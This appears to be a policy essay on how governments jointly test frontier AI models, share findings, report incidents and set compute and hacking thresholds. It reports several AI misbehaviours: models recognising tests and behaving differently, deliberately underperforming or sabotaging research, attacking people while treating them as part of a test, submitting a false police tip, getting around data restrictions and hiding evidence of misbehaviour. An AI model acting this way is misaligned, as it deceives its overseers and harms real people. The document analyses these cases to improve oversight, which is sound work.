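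The human markers also disagreed with each other, for instance about whether sending personal data to a doctor without removing the name counts as a leak. Translation added more noise. A translator might change a name in a task but not in the tool the task relied on, and the tool would then fail.

In the hacking strand, which the UK led, several institutes ran the same tests themselves. AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia's institute tested two open-weight models, E and F, on the 40 professional-level challenges in the Cybench benchmark and the 79 challenges in another benchmark, Intercode. They began with the same settings, including ten attempts at each task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Each institute then varied some of the settings, one at a time.

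The choice of benchmark affected success more than anything else. Changing the agent's instructions or taking away one of its tools made no significant difference. Raising the "temperature", a setting that makes a model's output more random, lowered Model E's success but not Model F's, perhaps because Model F's other settings already limited the randomness.

Governments that agree on a token budget for testing need to revise it regularly, because newer models may benefit from more tokens than older ones did. Model E ran out of tokens on about 81 percent of the Cybench tasks it failed, but doubling the limit barely helped, and neither it nor the other model tested gained much beyond 1 million tokens. On The Last Ones, however, AISI later found that newer models were still getting further at 100 million tokens.

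An institute that averaged the attempts at each task would have reported different scores from one that counted any success, even if their runs were identical. Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks on some attempts but not others, and Model E did the same on 39, so the choice of rule would have changed the score on about half the tasks. Running more than five attempts per task did little to reduce the uncertainty further.

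Seah and colleagues say the exercise was mainly about methods, and it served that purpose well. It was much less useful as a warning about any particular model, because the report identifies the models only by letter. The reports on the second and third exercises list the same nine participants, which do not include the United States, although the hacking strand used CAISI's software to run Cybench.

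Not all the members that took part learned how to run a test. Adan and colleagues found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute progressed from labelling outputs to writing ten fraud tasks and the tools for them, but no published record shows it running a model. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, ran tests that others had designed. Adan and colleagues consider an evaluator independent if it can choose its methods, publish its findings, repeat its tests and keep its programme going. A government whose institute only contributes tasks or labels still has to trust the score others produce.

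### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) distinguishes awareness that a model puts into words from awareness that shows only in its internal workings. Either kind can spoil a measurement if it changes how the model behaves.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on 2 December 2026, is about how easily a monitor can catch an AI agent doing something wrong. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. In 96 percent of cases in a pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation,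 which tests whether a model behaves as intended. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 also reported this figure in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

A model can consider this possibility without believing it or acting on it, so the 96 percent doesn't show how often results were distorted. Anthropic has published a closer measure. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed transcripts of Anthropic's automated behaviour audits, and a judge scored how far awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. The score was 6 or more out of 10 in 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three other recent Claude models. As cheema objects, Anthropic says little about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

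*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment that measured the effect directly. At the start of a task on which models often cheat, peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate dropped from 34 to 7 percent, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The experiment took a few days and used a single task environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. But institutes could share this design, running the same test with and without the cue and reporting both results.

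Believing that it is being tested can also make a model behave worse. When AISI replicated the July incident in simulation, Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) therefore advises evaluators to count bad conduct as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good conduct in a test that the model has recognised deserves less weight, because the model may be behaving well only because it knows it is being tested.

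This problem affects capability tests less, because a model may detect that a hacking challenge is artificial and still perform at its full ability. The concern with these tests is that a model might deliberately underperform, and evaluators can't tell from a low score whether it did so or lacked the ability.

One remedy is to make tests more realistic. AISI used Petri, Anthropic's testing tool, to build an environment that imitates a coding agent's work inside an AI company. Models considered the possibility that they were being tested much less often there than in Petri itself. Governments testing jointly would also have to match how realistic their tests are, because the same model may behave differently in a realistic test than in an obviously artificial one. In its guidance, the Network asks evaluators to report any awareness of being tested that a model expresses, and warns that a model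 may be aware without saying so.

### Who has a right to test?

An institute can download an open-weight model and test it however it chooses. To test a closed model, the institute needs either the developer's consent or a law that compels access.

The EU has such a law. Article 92 of its AI Act, adopted in 2024, lets the AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate systemic risks, or to check that the developer is complying with the Act if the information supplied is insufficient. The European Commission can request access through the model's programming interface or other technical means, including source code. Under Article 101, it can fine a developer that withholds access up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's original timetable, these enforcement powers were to start in August 2026. Developers of the most capable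 models must also run their own evaluations, and the EU's code of practice requires these to be reproducible.

Companies give the UK government access to their models voluntarily. AISI says it has "priority access to top models", and companies have let it test some of them before release. With their cooperation, the government had been testing models for two years by December 2025, for capabilities including hacking and help with biology and chemistry, according to its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025).

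The United States also relies on consent, so companies can decline to have their models tested. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that called for a way to test the hacking ability of advanced American models before their public release. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House had finished the testing framework by early August and was discussing next steps.

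A developer may be more willing to give an unfinished model, with its safeguards off, to an institute it works with voluntarily than to a regulator that can fine it. But the developer can also end a voluntary arrangement, so an institute that fears losing access has a reason to soften embarrassing results. The EU's power is more useful when a company refuses to cooperate, but it isn't a general right to test every model before release, and it doesn't help institutes in Britain or Japan.

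Results may not be comparable if institutes test different versions of a model. One institute might test an early version without safeguards and another the finished product with its filters on, yet both reports would use the same model name. To avoid this, a developer could give every participating institute the same version on the same terms. If the developer won't, one institute could run the tests while the others choose some of the tasks and inspect the full transcripts. This would let the others catch many scoring errors, though they would not be repeating the tests independently.

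### Testing for self-improvement and loss of control

A serious objection is that governments are agreeing on how to measure the easier dangers. The Network's guidance covers automated tests, mostly of what a model can do when it answers questions. It doesn't cover tests of agents, studies of how a model tends to behave, or experiments on how much a model helps people, which it leaves for other documents. Self-improvement and loss of control would show up mainly in agents and how they tend to behave.

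Self-improvement is hard to test because it happens across a whole company over months, with people and AI working together, and no single task captures all of that. Anthropic and OpenAI have given figures for AI's part in their research, but these can't be compared because one is a share of the work and the other is a count of hours. A government couldn't use them to tell which company is closer to automating its research.

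Loss of control depends on both what a model can do and what it is inclined to do, and evaluation awareness interferes most with tests of inclination. Even developers are unsure how much it interferes. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that testing before release is still necessary but cannot be the main means of control. It would rely more on releasing models in stages, monitoring them in use, handling incidents and renewing permission periodically.

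Institutes can test parts of the problem without a complete method. AISI has built simulations of models doing safety research inside an AI company, where a model that sabotaged the work could make its successors less safe. AISI worked with Anthropic to run these simulations on early versions of Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 and look for signs of sabotage before release. Another institute could run the same simulations on the same versions and compare transcripts. AISI's December findings on monitoring also show that a government institute can track a warning sign of this kind from one model to the next and publish unwelcome results.

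This reply is more convincing when tests find a problem than when they don't. If two institutes independently see a model sabotage research, their governments have good reason to act, whatever threshold they have agreed for responding. If neither sees it, the model may be trustworthy, or it may have recognised the test. To measure self-improvement, governments could start by asking every developer for the same measurement, such as how long a fixed set of research tasks takes its staff with and without AI. Companies would have to let outsiders check the answers, because the most important work takes place on models that nobody outside the company has seen.

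## Who should be told what the tests and incidents show?

The public should learn what a frontier model can do and how sure the testers are. Government AI institutes abroad should get the full test record, and a few ministers and security officials should get the details that would also help an attacker. Governments have set up a fair number of ways to inform the public but far fewer to inform one another, and many warnings still start when a company notices something in its own records and decides to report it.

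### Three levels of disclosure

A workable system would divide findings into public, confidential and secret ones, roughly as follows. The times run from when someone confirms a finding.

| Level | Contents | Recipients | Speed | What could leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Conclusions, methods, accounts of incidents | Anyone | Weeks, or once a fix is out; yearly for scientific reports | Clues to flaws that nobody has fixed |
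| Confidential | Full scores, test settings, transcripts, private tasks | Staff of government AI institutes | Days | Test tasks, company methods, records of successful attacks |
| Secret | Exact flaws, likely targets, thefts of weights, intelligence about attackers | Named ministers and security officials | Hours | Targets and intelligence sources |

One finding can be shared at every level. If Heron could break into a common type of hospital software, country A's cybersecurity agency would tell its counterpart in B within hours. B's institute would get the settings and transcripts within days, and the public would get an account once the software's maker had released a fix.

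### What the public learns

Two scientific panels give every government a common account of the published evidence. The older one produces the *International AI Safety Report*, which the UK commissioned at Bletchley in 2023. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) describes how the interim edition was written. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired it and had full editorial control. Advisers from 30 countries, the EU and the UN commented on drafts and could record a dissent. Ireland's adviser did so, objecting that the tone was "excessively negative". The writers relied on published sources and had no way to take in classified or proprietary data. Full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026.

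The UN General Assembly created the other panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and write a yearly summary of the evidence on AI's risks, opportunities and effects. They may not prescribe policy or cover military uses.

Pouget and colleagues had recommended that governments help write the UN's report, as they do at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), where 195 states approve the summary line by line. They argued that governments are readier to act on findings they have helped to write. Under their proposal, a separate group of independent scientists would report on advanced AI each year. But an IPCC assessment usually takes five to seven years, and a UN report that slow would describe models nobody used any more. The UN's choice of independent experts and a yearly schedule suits the subject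 better, although it leaves governments freer to ignore the findings.

Neither panel can provide urgent warnings. A country without its own institute can learn from them that models are getting better at hacking, but not what a particular model did last week.

Companies and institutes publish faster, and even a careful public account can reveal too much. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models exploited a basic software flaw on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites and got around restrictions on data. Anthropic did not name the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. One of them, the Philadelphia police, named its own website in a public statement.

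### What institutes tell one another

The best-known confidential arrangement is the memorandum of understanding that the UK and the United States signed in April 2024. They agreed to align their testing methods, share information about the capabilities and risks of advanced models, run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model and explore staff exchanges. Such a memorandum expresses an intention and gives neither side a legal right to the other's results.

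Outsiders know about its use mainly from joint tests. In late 2024, the two institutes published assessments of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, having tested both before release. Their assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 followed in July 2026. These assessments show that the institutes can work together on a single model, but reveal little about how often or how quickly they exchange unpublished results. The developers had given both institutes access for the 2024 tests, so those tests don't show whether one institute would tell the other something a developer wanted to keep quiet.

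Sharing findings is harder when an institute depends on voluntary access, because it has usually promised the company confidentiality. A useful agreement between institutes would therefore need matching terms in each institute's agreements with developers. Institutes and developers could agree in advance that certain findings, such as a model's ability to take over a defended network, will go to listed partners without a new request for permission.

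More recipients also mean more chances of a leak. Suppose, for illustration, that each institute has a 2 percent chance of losing control of a given file in a year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is then about 4 percent if two institutes hold the file (1 − 0.98²) and about 18 percent if all ten members of the Network hold it (1 − 0.98¹⁰). It makes sense to give every member the conclusion and the test settings, but to send records of successful attacks only to institutes that will use them. Attackers also target specialist evaluators. METR disclosed in August that it had had two notable security incidents earlier in 2026, and that attackers had stolen a key to one of its software services.

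### Secret briefings

Little is publicly known about secret briefings. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic briefed the White House on the October cases that involved American federal, state and local agencies. In Britain, the prime minister's office published the AISI directors' letter on self-improving AI a day after the directors briefed him, so a minister's briefing can have a public version.

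The recipients should be named people with named deputies, since a warning sent to a ministry's general inbox may go unread. They need authority to order an urgent repair, disconnect a system or call a counterpart abroad. The list should be short because a leak at this level would do the most damage. It would help attackers choose targets and might reveal how a spy agency found out who had stolen a model's weights.

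### How a warning reaches another country

Suppose that during a test in country A, an agent running on Heron breaks into the network of a port operator in country B. Someone first has to notice the break-in, most likely by searching the company's logs. The company works out what the model did and whom it affected, then tells the port and A's government. A's officials decide whether anyone else is exposed, remove any details they can't share and call their contact in B. B's cyber security agency can then warn other operators that use the same software. A delay at any step holds up all the later ones.

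Few countries have reasonably stable domestic arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) looked for public evidence of such arrangements in 24 countries and found it in at most seven (fewer than 30 percent). The study also found marked gaps in the exchange of risk information across borders.

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page for tips about an unsolved murder. The model wrote that it had seen someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. Its instructions prohibited it from logging in, entering personal data or submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model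 Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), which cites local television coverage. The company told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*. The police then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached an investigator. They called the delay "unacceptable".

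The tip went unnoticed for 72 days, and Anthropic took another nine to report it to the police. A deadline that starts when the company discovers an incident would have shortened only those nine days. With a limit of 72 hours, the police would have heard by 1 October, which would have cut the 81-day delay by six days. If companies also had to review the logs of any test on live websites within a week, Anthropic would have found the tip by 25 July and told the police by 28 July. In October, Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked. With the one-week rule, it might have done so about ten weeks earlier.

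Existing deadlines mostly start when a company discovers an incident, which gives it a slight reason not to look very hard. California's SB 53, as the legislature passed it in 2025, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models sets limits of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. Anthropic's nine days would have met the 15-day limits, though the false tip was probably too minor to count under either set of rules.

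Requiring companies to look for incidents would be expensive, but recent experience suggests that large ones could manage it. After Anthropic learned in August of a break-in by one of its models seven months earlier, it widened its search from about 141,000 transcripts to 481 million. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed them. The search found no further cases as serious as the four break-ins already known. But it relied on one AI system to catch the misconduct of others, and METR warned in October that models are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. Companies therefore need logs that a model under test cannot alter.

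AISI reported its own incident more quickly. According to Anthropic, the institute publicly reported on 4 August what Mythos 5 had done to people outside its July test. AISI had run the test itself, so it did not have to wait for a company to tell it.

The Philadelphia case did not require a cross-border warning. If the form had belonged to a police force in Kenya, Anthropic could have written to that force directly, but probably no one would have had to tell the Kenyan government. The signatories of the Paris Declaration saw value in exploring a mechanism for such warnings, and the United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents in September, as Axios reported, but neither arrangement creates a general duty to warn.

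### The nuclear convention of 1986

After Chernobyl, states accepted a duty to notify one another of nuclear accidents. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, but the Soviet government announced the accident only on the evening of the 28th, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected radiation. By the end of September, governments had adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident.

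The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident applies when an accident may send radioactive material across a border in amounts that matter for another country's safety. The country where the accident happened must notify those that may be affected "forthwith", directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. It must first give the nature, time and, where appropriate, exact place of the accident. It must then send information about the cause, the release and its likely spread, with updates as the situation changes. It can ask for this further information to stay confidential. Each party to the convention names a contact point that other countries can reach at any hour.

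An AI agreement could copy most of this procedure. The most useful part is the short first notice, which doesn't have to wait for an investigation. Anthropic could have made one phone call to Philadelphia on 28 September and explained the cause later.

The trigger for nuclear warnings would be harder to copy. Instruments can measure a release of radiation, but officials would have to argue about whether a model's unauthorised act was serious enough to report. An agreement could reduce the argument by listing events that always count, such as a model gaining access to an outside system, a theft of model weights or a failed attempt to shut a model down. A warning about a software flaw, unlike most nuclear warnings, can also help people cause more harm, so it would have to go first to those who can repair the flaw.

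A more serious weakness is that the convention sets no deadline in hours and no penalty, so it depends heavily on other countries being able to detect an accident for themselves. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe picked up radioactive ruthenium. The evidence pointed to the southern Urals, and although Russia denied being the source, its neighbours at least knew that something had happened. But if a model breaks out of a test and leaves no obvious damage, the only record may be in the developer's logs, and a government that doesn't require its companies to search those logs has nothing to report.

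### What METR knew and could not publish

A duty to report incidents would also miss dangers that build up without an incident. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and interviews with staff, but that METR did not try the unreleased models itself. Most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They attributed roughly 80 percent of the increase to AI.

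The public can read that conclusion but not most of the reasons for it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. METR had secured the right to say when Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

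The evidence that remains supports very different interpretations. In METR's main analysis of benchmark scores, the rate of improvement is 1.9 times the earlier pace. Other assumptions about task difficulty give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. An official who saw only these figures could reasonably conclude that little had changed or that the pace had almost tripled. METR had further evidence for choosing between these interpretations, and it conceded that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

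Anthropic's August risk report shows how leaving detail out of a public version can change what officials conclude. The public version stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, put the central estimate just below two. It described that estimate as more likely too high than too low, but said a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. If a group of governments had agreed that a doubling would trigger new duties, officials with only the public version would have concluded that it had not happened, while those with the private version would have known that it might have. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models in mid-July was low,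 but considers it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold.

Visible redactions are still better than silent omissions because readers at least know where the gaps are, as they did by November. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report also relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including internal research tests and a staff survey. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that METR had seen some of this evidence through other work but had not assessed whether leaving it out was justified.

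### Trade secrets, security flaws and intelligence

Anthropic has a reasonable case for some secrecy. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details could show other labs how to go faster. If so, publishing them would speed up the process that worries METR. This is a good argument against publishing the details, but a much weaker one against sharing them with a few officials who don't build models.

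The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena the evidence from Anthropic, a proposal Mowshowitz (2026) backs in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI). A subpoena would inform American legislators, but not the British or Japanese governments unless Congress or the administration chose to share what it learned.

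Governments could instead agree on a secure reading room. A few specialists from several institutes would read the unredacted report there, take no copies, and answer set questions for their ministers, such as how large the speed-up is, how confident the specialists are, and whether the hidden evidence makes the published conclusion look too strong or too weak. Some secrets would still leak through what the specialists remember, and the company's government might refuse entry to foreigners. Companies may also show evaluators less if everything they show is passed on to governments. METR got more access than it had expected, and that goodwill is worth protecting. A legal duty to brief governments should therefore fall on the developer, and the evaluator should confirm only that the briefing was complete.

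Security flaws should be made public only after a delay. Software researchers commonly give a maker about 90 days to repair a flaw before they publish it. Governments could set a similar limit for AI incidents, warning defenders at once and publishing when the repair is ready or the time runs out. Without a limit, a company could leave a flaw unrepaired and cite it as a reason to stay silent.

Intelligence rules can stop a government from sharing a warning even when it wants to. An agency that receives a secret from an ally normally needs the ally's consent to pass it on, so if an American intelligence report reached AISI, the institute might be unable to warn Kenya or Singapore, although both belong to the Network. Agencies already have a partial remedy, the tear line, which is a line on the page below which the writer puts a less sensitive summary that the recipient can share more widely.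 For Heron, a summary sent to every member might list the software to update but leave out how anyone learned of the danger. Institutes can avoid some of the problem by keeping their test results out of classified files unless the results draw on intelligence.

### Protection for whistleblowers

All these arrangements fail if a company hides a finding or doesn't recognise it as one. Staff may then be the only people who can report it, and if they do, they risk losing their jobs and shares and being sued.

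American law partly protects people who report dangers at AI companies. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets people reveal a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected breach of the law. But an engineer who finds that a model can take over company networks may have no breach to report, because building such a model may be legal. California's SB 53 covers warnings about catastrophic danger, but it mainly protects employees whose job is to deal with such risks. The EU's whistleblower directive also covers contractors and lets people report directly to an authority, and its protections extend to people who report breaches of the AI Act.

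In the Paris Declaration, governments promised confidential channels, but these are of little use to people who can be sued for using them. The law should protect anyone, including contractors and outside evaluators, who reports a model they have reasonable grounds to believe is seriously dangerous, even if the company has broken no rule. They should be able to go directly to a named official with the clearance to hear the details, and confidentiality agreements should not be enforceable against such reports. An employer that dismisses someone soon after they make a report should have to prove that it had another reason. This protection need not extend to publishing model weights or working attack code.

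Reports across borders need separate rules. An American engineer who gives a trade secret to AISI falls outside the 2016 act's protection, because a British institute isn't a federal, state or local authority. Governments could agree to protect disclosures to one another's institutes. If the American government wouldn't agree to that, the engineer could report to CAISI, which would have to pass the warning to its partners within a set time, without the engineer's name. But this second route depends on the American government wanting its partners to know.

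## What level of capability should trigger joint action?

Governments can agree on joint duties in advance only if they also agree on when those duties begin. The duties could begin when a model's training uses a set amount of computation (a compute threshold) or when the model reaches a set level of ability (a capability threshold). Governments can apply a compute threshold earlier, but a capability threshold is more directly tied to the danger. A sensible agreement would use computation to decide which models to test and ability to decide which ones to restrict.

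| | Compute threshold | Capability threshold |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Operations used in training | Success at stated tasks |
| When governments can know it | Before training, as the developer's estimate | Mostly after training, sometimes after release |
| How it fails | Better methods give the same ability for less computation | Testers draw out too little, the model underperforms, or the tasks become too easy |

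### Counting the operations

The standard estimate of training computation is

6 × parameters × training tokens.

The parameters here are the model's weights. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per weight to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights afterwards. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs

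6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP).

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. This model would use 63 percent of that amount, so the presumption would not apply. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their thresholds at 10²⁶ FLOP, about 16 times the model's total. SB 53 also counts compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and it reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The 10²⁶ threshold comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

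Lowering the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP would cover many more models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, uses Epoch AI's estimates as of May 2026 to count three models above 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen more between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. Claude Mythos Preview is not among the three, although it had finished AISI's The Last Ones a month earlier. It may have used less computation than they did, but more likely outsiders had no good figure for it. Governments that want a reliable count will have to get the figures from developers.

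Governments will also need a common rule for counting computation. Many recent models use only some of their weights for each token. If a model has a trillion weights but uses only 50 billion for each token, a developer who bases the calculation on the full trillion will report 20 times too much computation.

### How a compute threshold ages

Suppose, for illustration, that training methods become three times more efficient each year. The ability that took 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP would require 2.1 × 10²⁴ after one year and about 7 × 10²³ after two. A model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would fall below the EU's threshold in slightly over two years.

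The true rate is uncertain. *The Closing Window* cites estimates from three to 60 times a year. At 60 times a year, the same ability would need less than 2 × 10²¹ FLOP after two years. The fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ would take under seven months, which could easily be less time than a legislature needs to amend the figure.

It isn't even obvious whether the compute threshold should rise or fall. Belfield expects it to rise over time, so that it keeps covering only a few frontier models. *The Closing Window* argues that it must fall, because a dangerous ability will need less and less computation. Raising the threshold keeps officials informed about the leading developers, while lowering it tracks a fixed level of danger and so covers more developers every year. If progress continued, a single consumer graphics chip might eventually be enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, and counting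 operations would no longer be practical.

Computation spent after training weakens the measure further. Running a model takes about two operations per weight per token, ignoring some extra computation for long texts. If the 70-billion-parameter model works through 100 million tokens, AISI's limit on The Last Ones, it uses about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or roughly one part in 450,000 of its training total. Newer models still benefit from extra tokens at that scale, so an attacker can gain ability with computation that no training threshold counts. *The Closing Window* points out that if dangerous uses needed a lot of running time, only large data centres could supply it, and governments could monitor those, but 100 million tokens is too little for such monitoring to help.

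Small models can also acquire abilities from large ones through distillation, in which a developer trains the small model on the large one's outputs. An early version of the RAISE Act explicitly named distilled models. Legislators later removed the reference, which could have missed small, powerful models made in other ways. A pending Michigan bill would instead cover a developer based on its spending, if it spent over $5 million on computation for a model and over $100 million on its models in the previous 12 months. Spending thresholds might cover cheap models from rich developers, but countries would have to agree on how to price chips and electricity.

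The EU's remedy is more flexible because its AI Office can designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as a systemic risk. California's legislators considered and then dropped a weaker version, in which the attorney general would have reported dangerous smaller developers to the legislature. An international agreement would need a similar power, and its members would have to decide who held it.

Despite these faults, a compute threshold is useful as an early warning. The EU requires developers to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that they will cross it. Belfield would have companies notify governments before a large training run, then submit a risk assessment, and perhaps eventually wait for approval. Notice alone gives institutes time to prepare their tests. Some draft treaties would go further and prohibit training above a threshold, which would need to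 be far more reliable than one used only for warning.

### A usable threshold for hacking

According to CSIS, reports that the AI model Mythos Preview was skilled at finding software flaws led the White House in 2026 to briefly explore a government review of the most capable models before release. Compliance with the order it issued that June, however, was voluntary. Officials had no agreed threshold for deciding when to act or what to do.

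Company thresholds are often too vague for governments to adopt jointly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary safety framework, has one for models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Two institutes could disagree in good faith about what counts as "significantly". Anthropic concedes that it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold.

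Laws also differ over which harms count. The American state laws that CSIS compared look for more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, whereas the EU includes disrupted infrastructure and violations of fundamental rights. A hacking threshold can avoid part of that argument by naming an act instead of a death toll. Here is one that governments could adopt, with illustrative numbers:

*A model crosses the line if it can take over a defended company network, without human help, in at least one attempt in five.*

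To test this, a government institute would switch off the model's safeguards and give it one attempt at each of 40 private simulated networks. The networks would be about as hard as AISI's Zero Energy, but would have automated defenders that respond to alarms. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens.

| Networks taken over | Likely position | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | Below the line | None; retest after six months or a major upgrade |
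| 4 to 12 | Unclear | Tell partner institutes within 24 hours; hold wider release and publication of the weights for 30 days while a second institute tests on new networks |
| 13 or more | Above the line | Only vetted defenders may use the hacking ability, and the weights stay private; review after six months |

The cut-offs allow for chance. A model that succeeds exactly one time in five would score 3 or lower in about 3 percent of tests, and 13 or higher in about 4 percent. This assumes the attempts are independent. If the networks closely resemble one another, 40 attempts provide less evidence than 40 independent ones would.

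A single cut-off would be worse than the unclear band, even though the band looks wide. If governments acted only at 13 or more successes, they would miss a model able to take control of 30 percent of such networks, well above the stated level, 58 percent of the time. If they imposed the full restrictions at 4 successes, they would catch a model with a 10 percent success rate, half the stated level, also 58 percent of the time. Testing on more networks would reduce both errors but require more money and skilled staff. The 30-day hold deals with the doubtful cases using less of both.

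The two OpenAI models that solved Zero Energy might already be over this line, although this test would add defenders. For a released model, the company would have to show that its safeguards keep the hacking ability from unvetted users.

Tests also have to get harder as models improve. METR measured how long a piece of work Mythos Preview could handle, but only five of its 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more, The Decoder reported. METR therefore gave no precise estimate above that length. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also found that abilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure. An agreement should oblige institutes to start building harder test networks before the best models solve nearly all the current ones.

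### Anthropic's declaration of 10 November

A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research is much harder to write. Under Anthropic's policy, the threshold is met if the company's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It would also be met if Anthropic were to "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate at which AI capabilities improve. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of that doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring still greater acceleration.

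Doubling here means fitting two years of progress into one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computation and three times better algorithms, which together give a ninefold "effective scaleup". A year at double the rate therefore brings an 81-fold increase (9 × 9), not an 18-fold one. Doubling researchers' productivity does not count in itself. Anthropic (2026) clarified this in April after readers noticed that the earlier wording could mean either doubled progress or doubled productivity.

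On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed in an amended share prospectus that it had met the threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company based this on how fast its research was advancing overall and on its forecasts for later models, not on anything its existing models had done. A day earlier, the company had said in its technical report on Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The statements are compatible, since the first concerns the direction of the company's research and the second concerns a single model.

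Anthropic had become steadily less sure during the year. In February, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the threshold, but admitted that ruling this out required more subjective judgement than it liked. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company had not adequately supported its case that the risk was very low. SiliconANGLE reported that by August Anthropic still put itself below the threshold but was "less confident". In its first prospectus, on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might notice a significant acceleration only afterwards, and a week later it added that this had already happened.

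Much of the evidence necessarily comes late. A benchmark shows faster progress only after researchers have built the better model, and they may already be using it to build the next one. A forecast avoids that delay, but outsiders find it harder to check. Anthropic had METR redact material that included forecasts for future models. Zinner notes that the prospectus doesn't identify the future models, the expected speed-up or the date.

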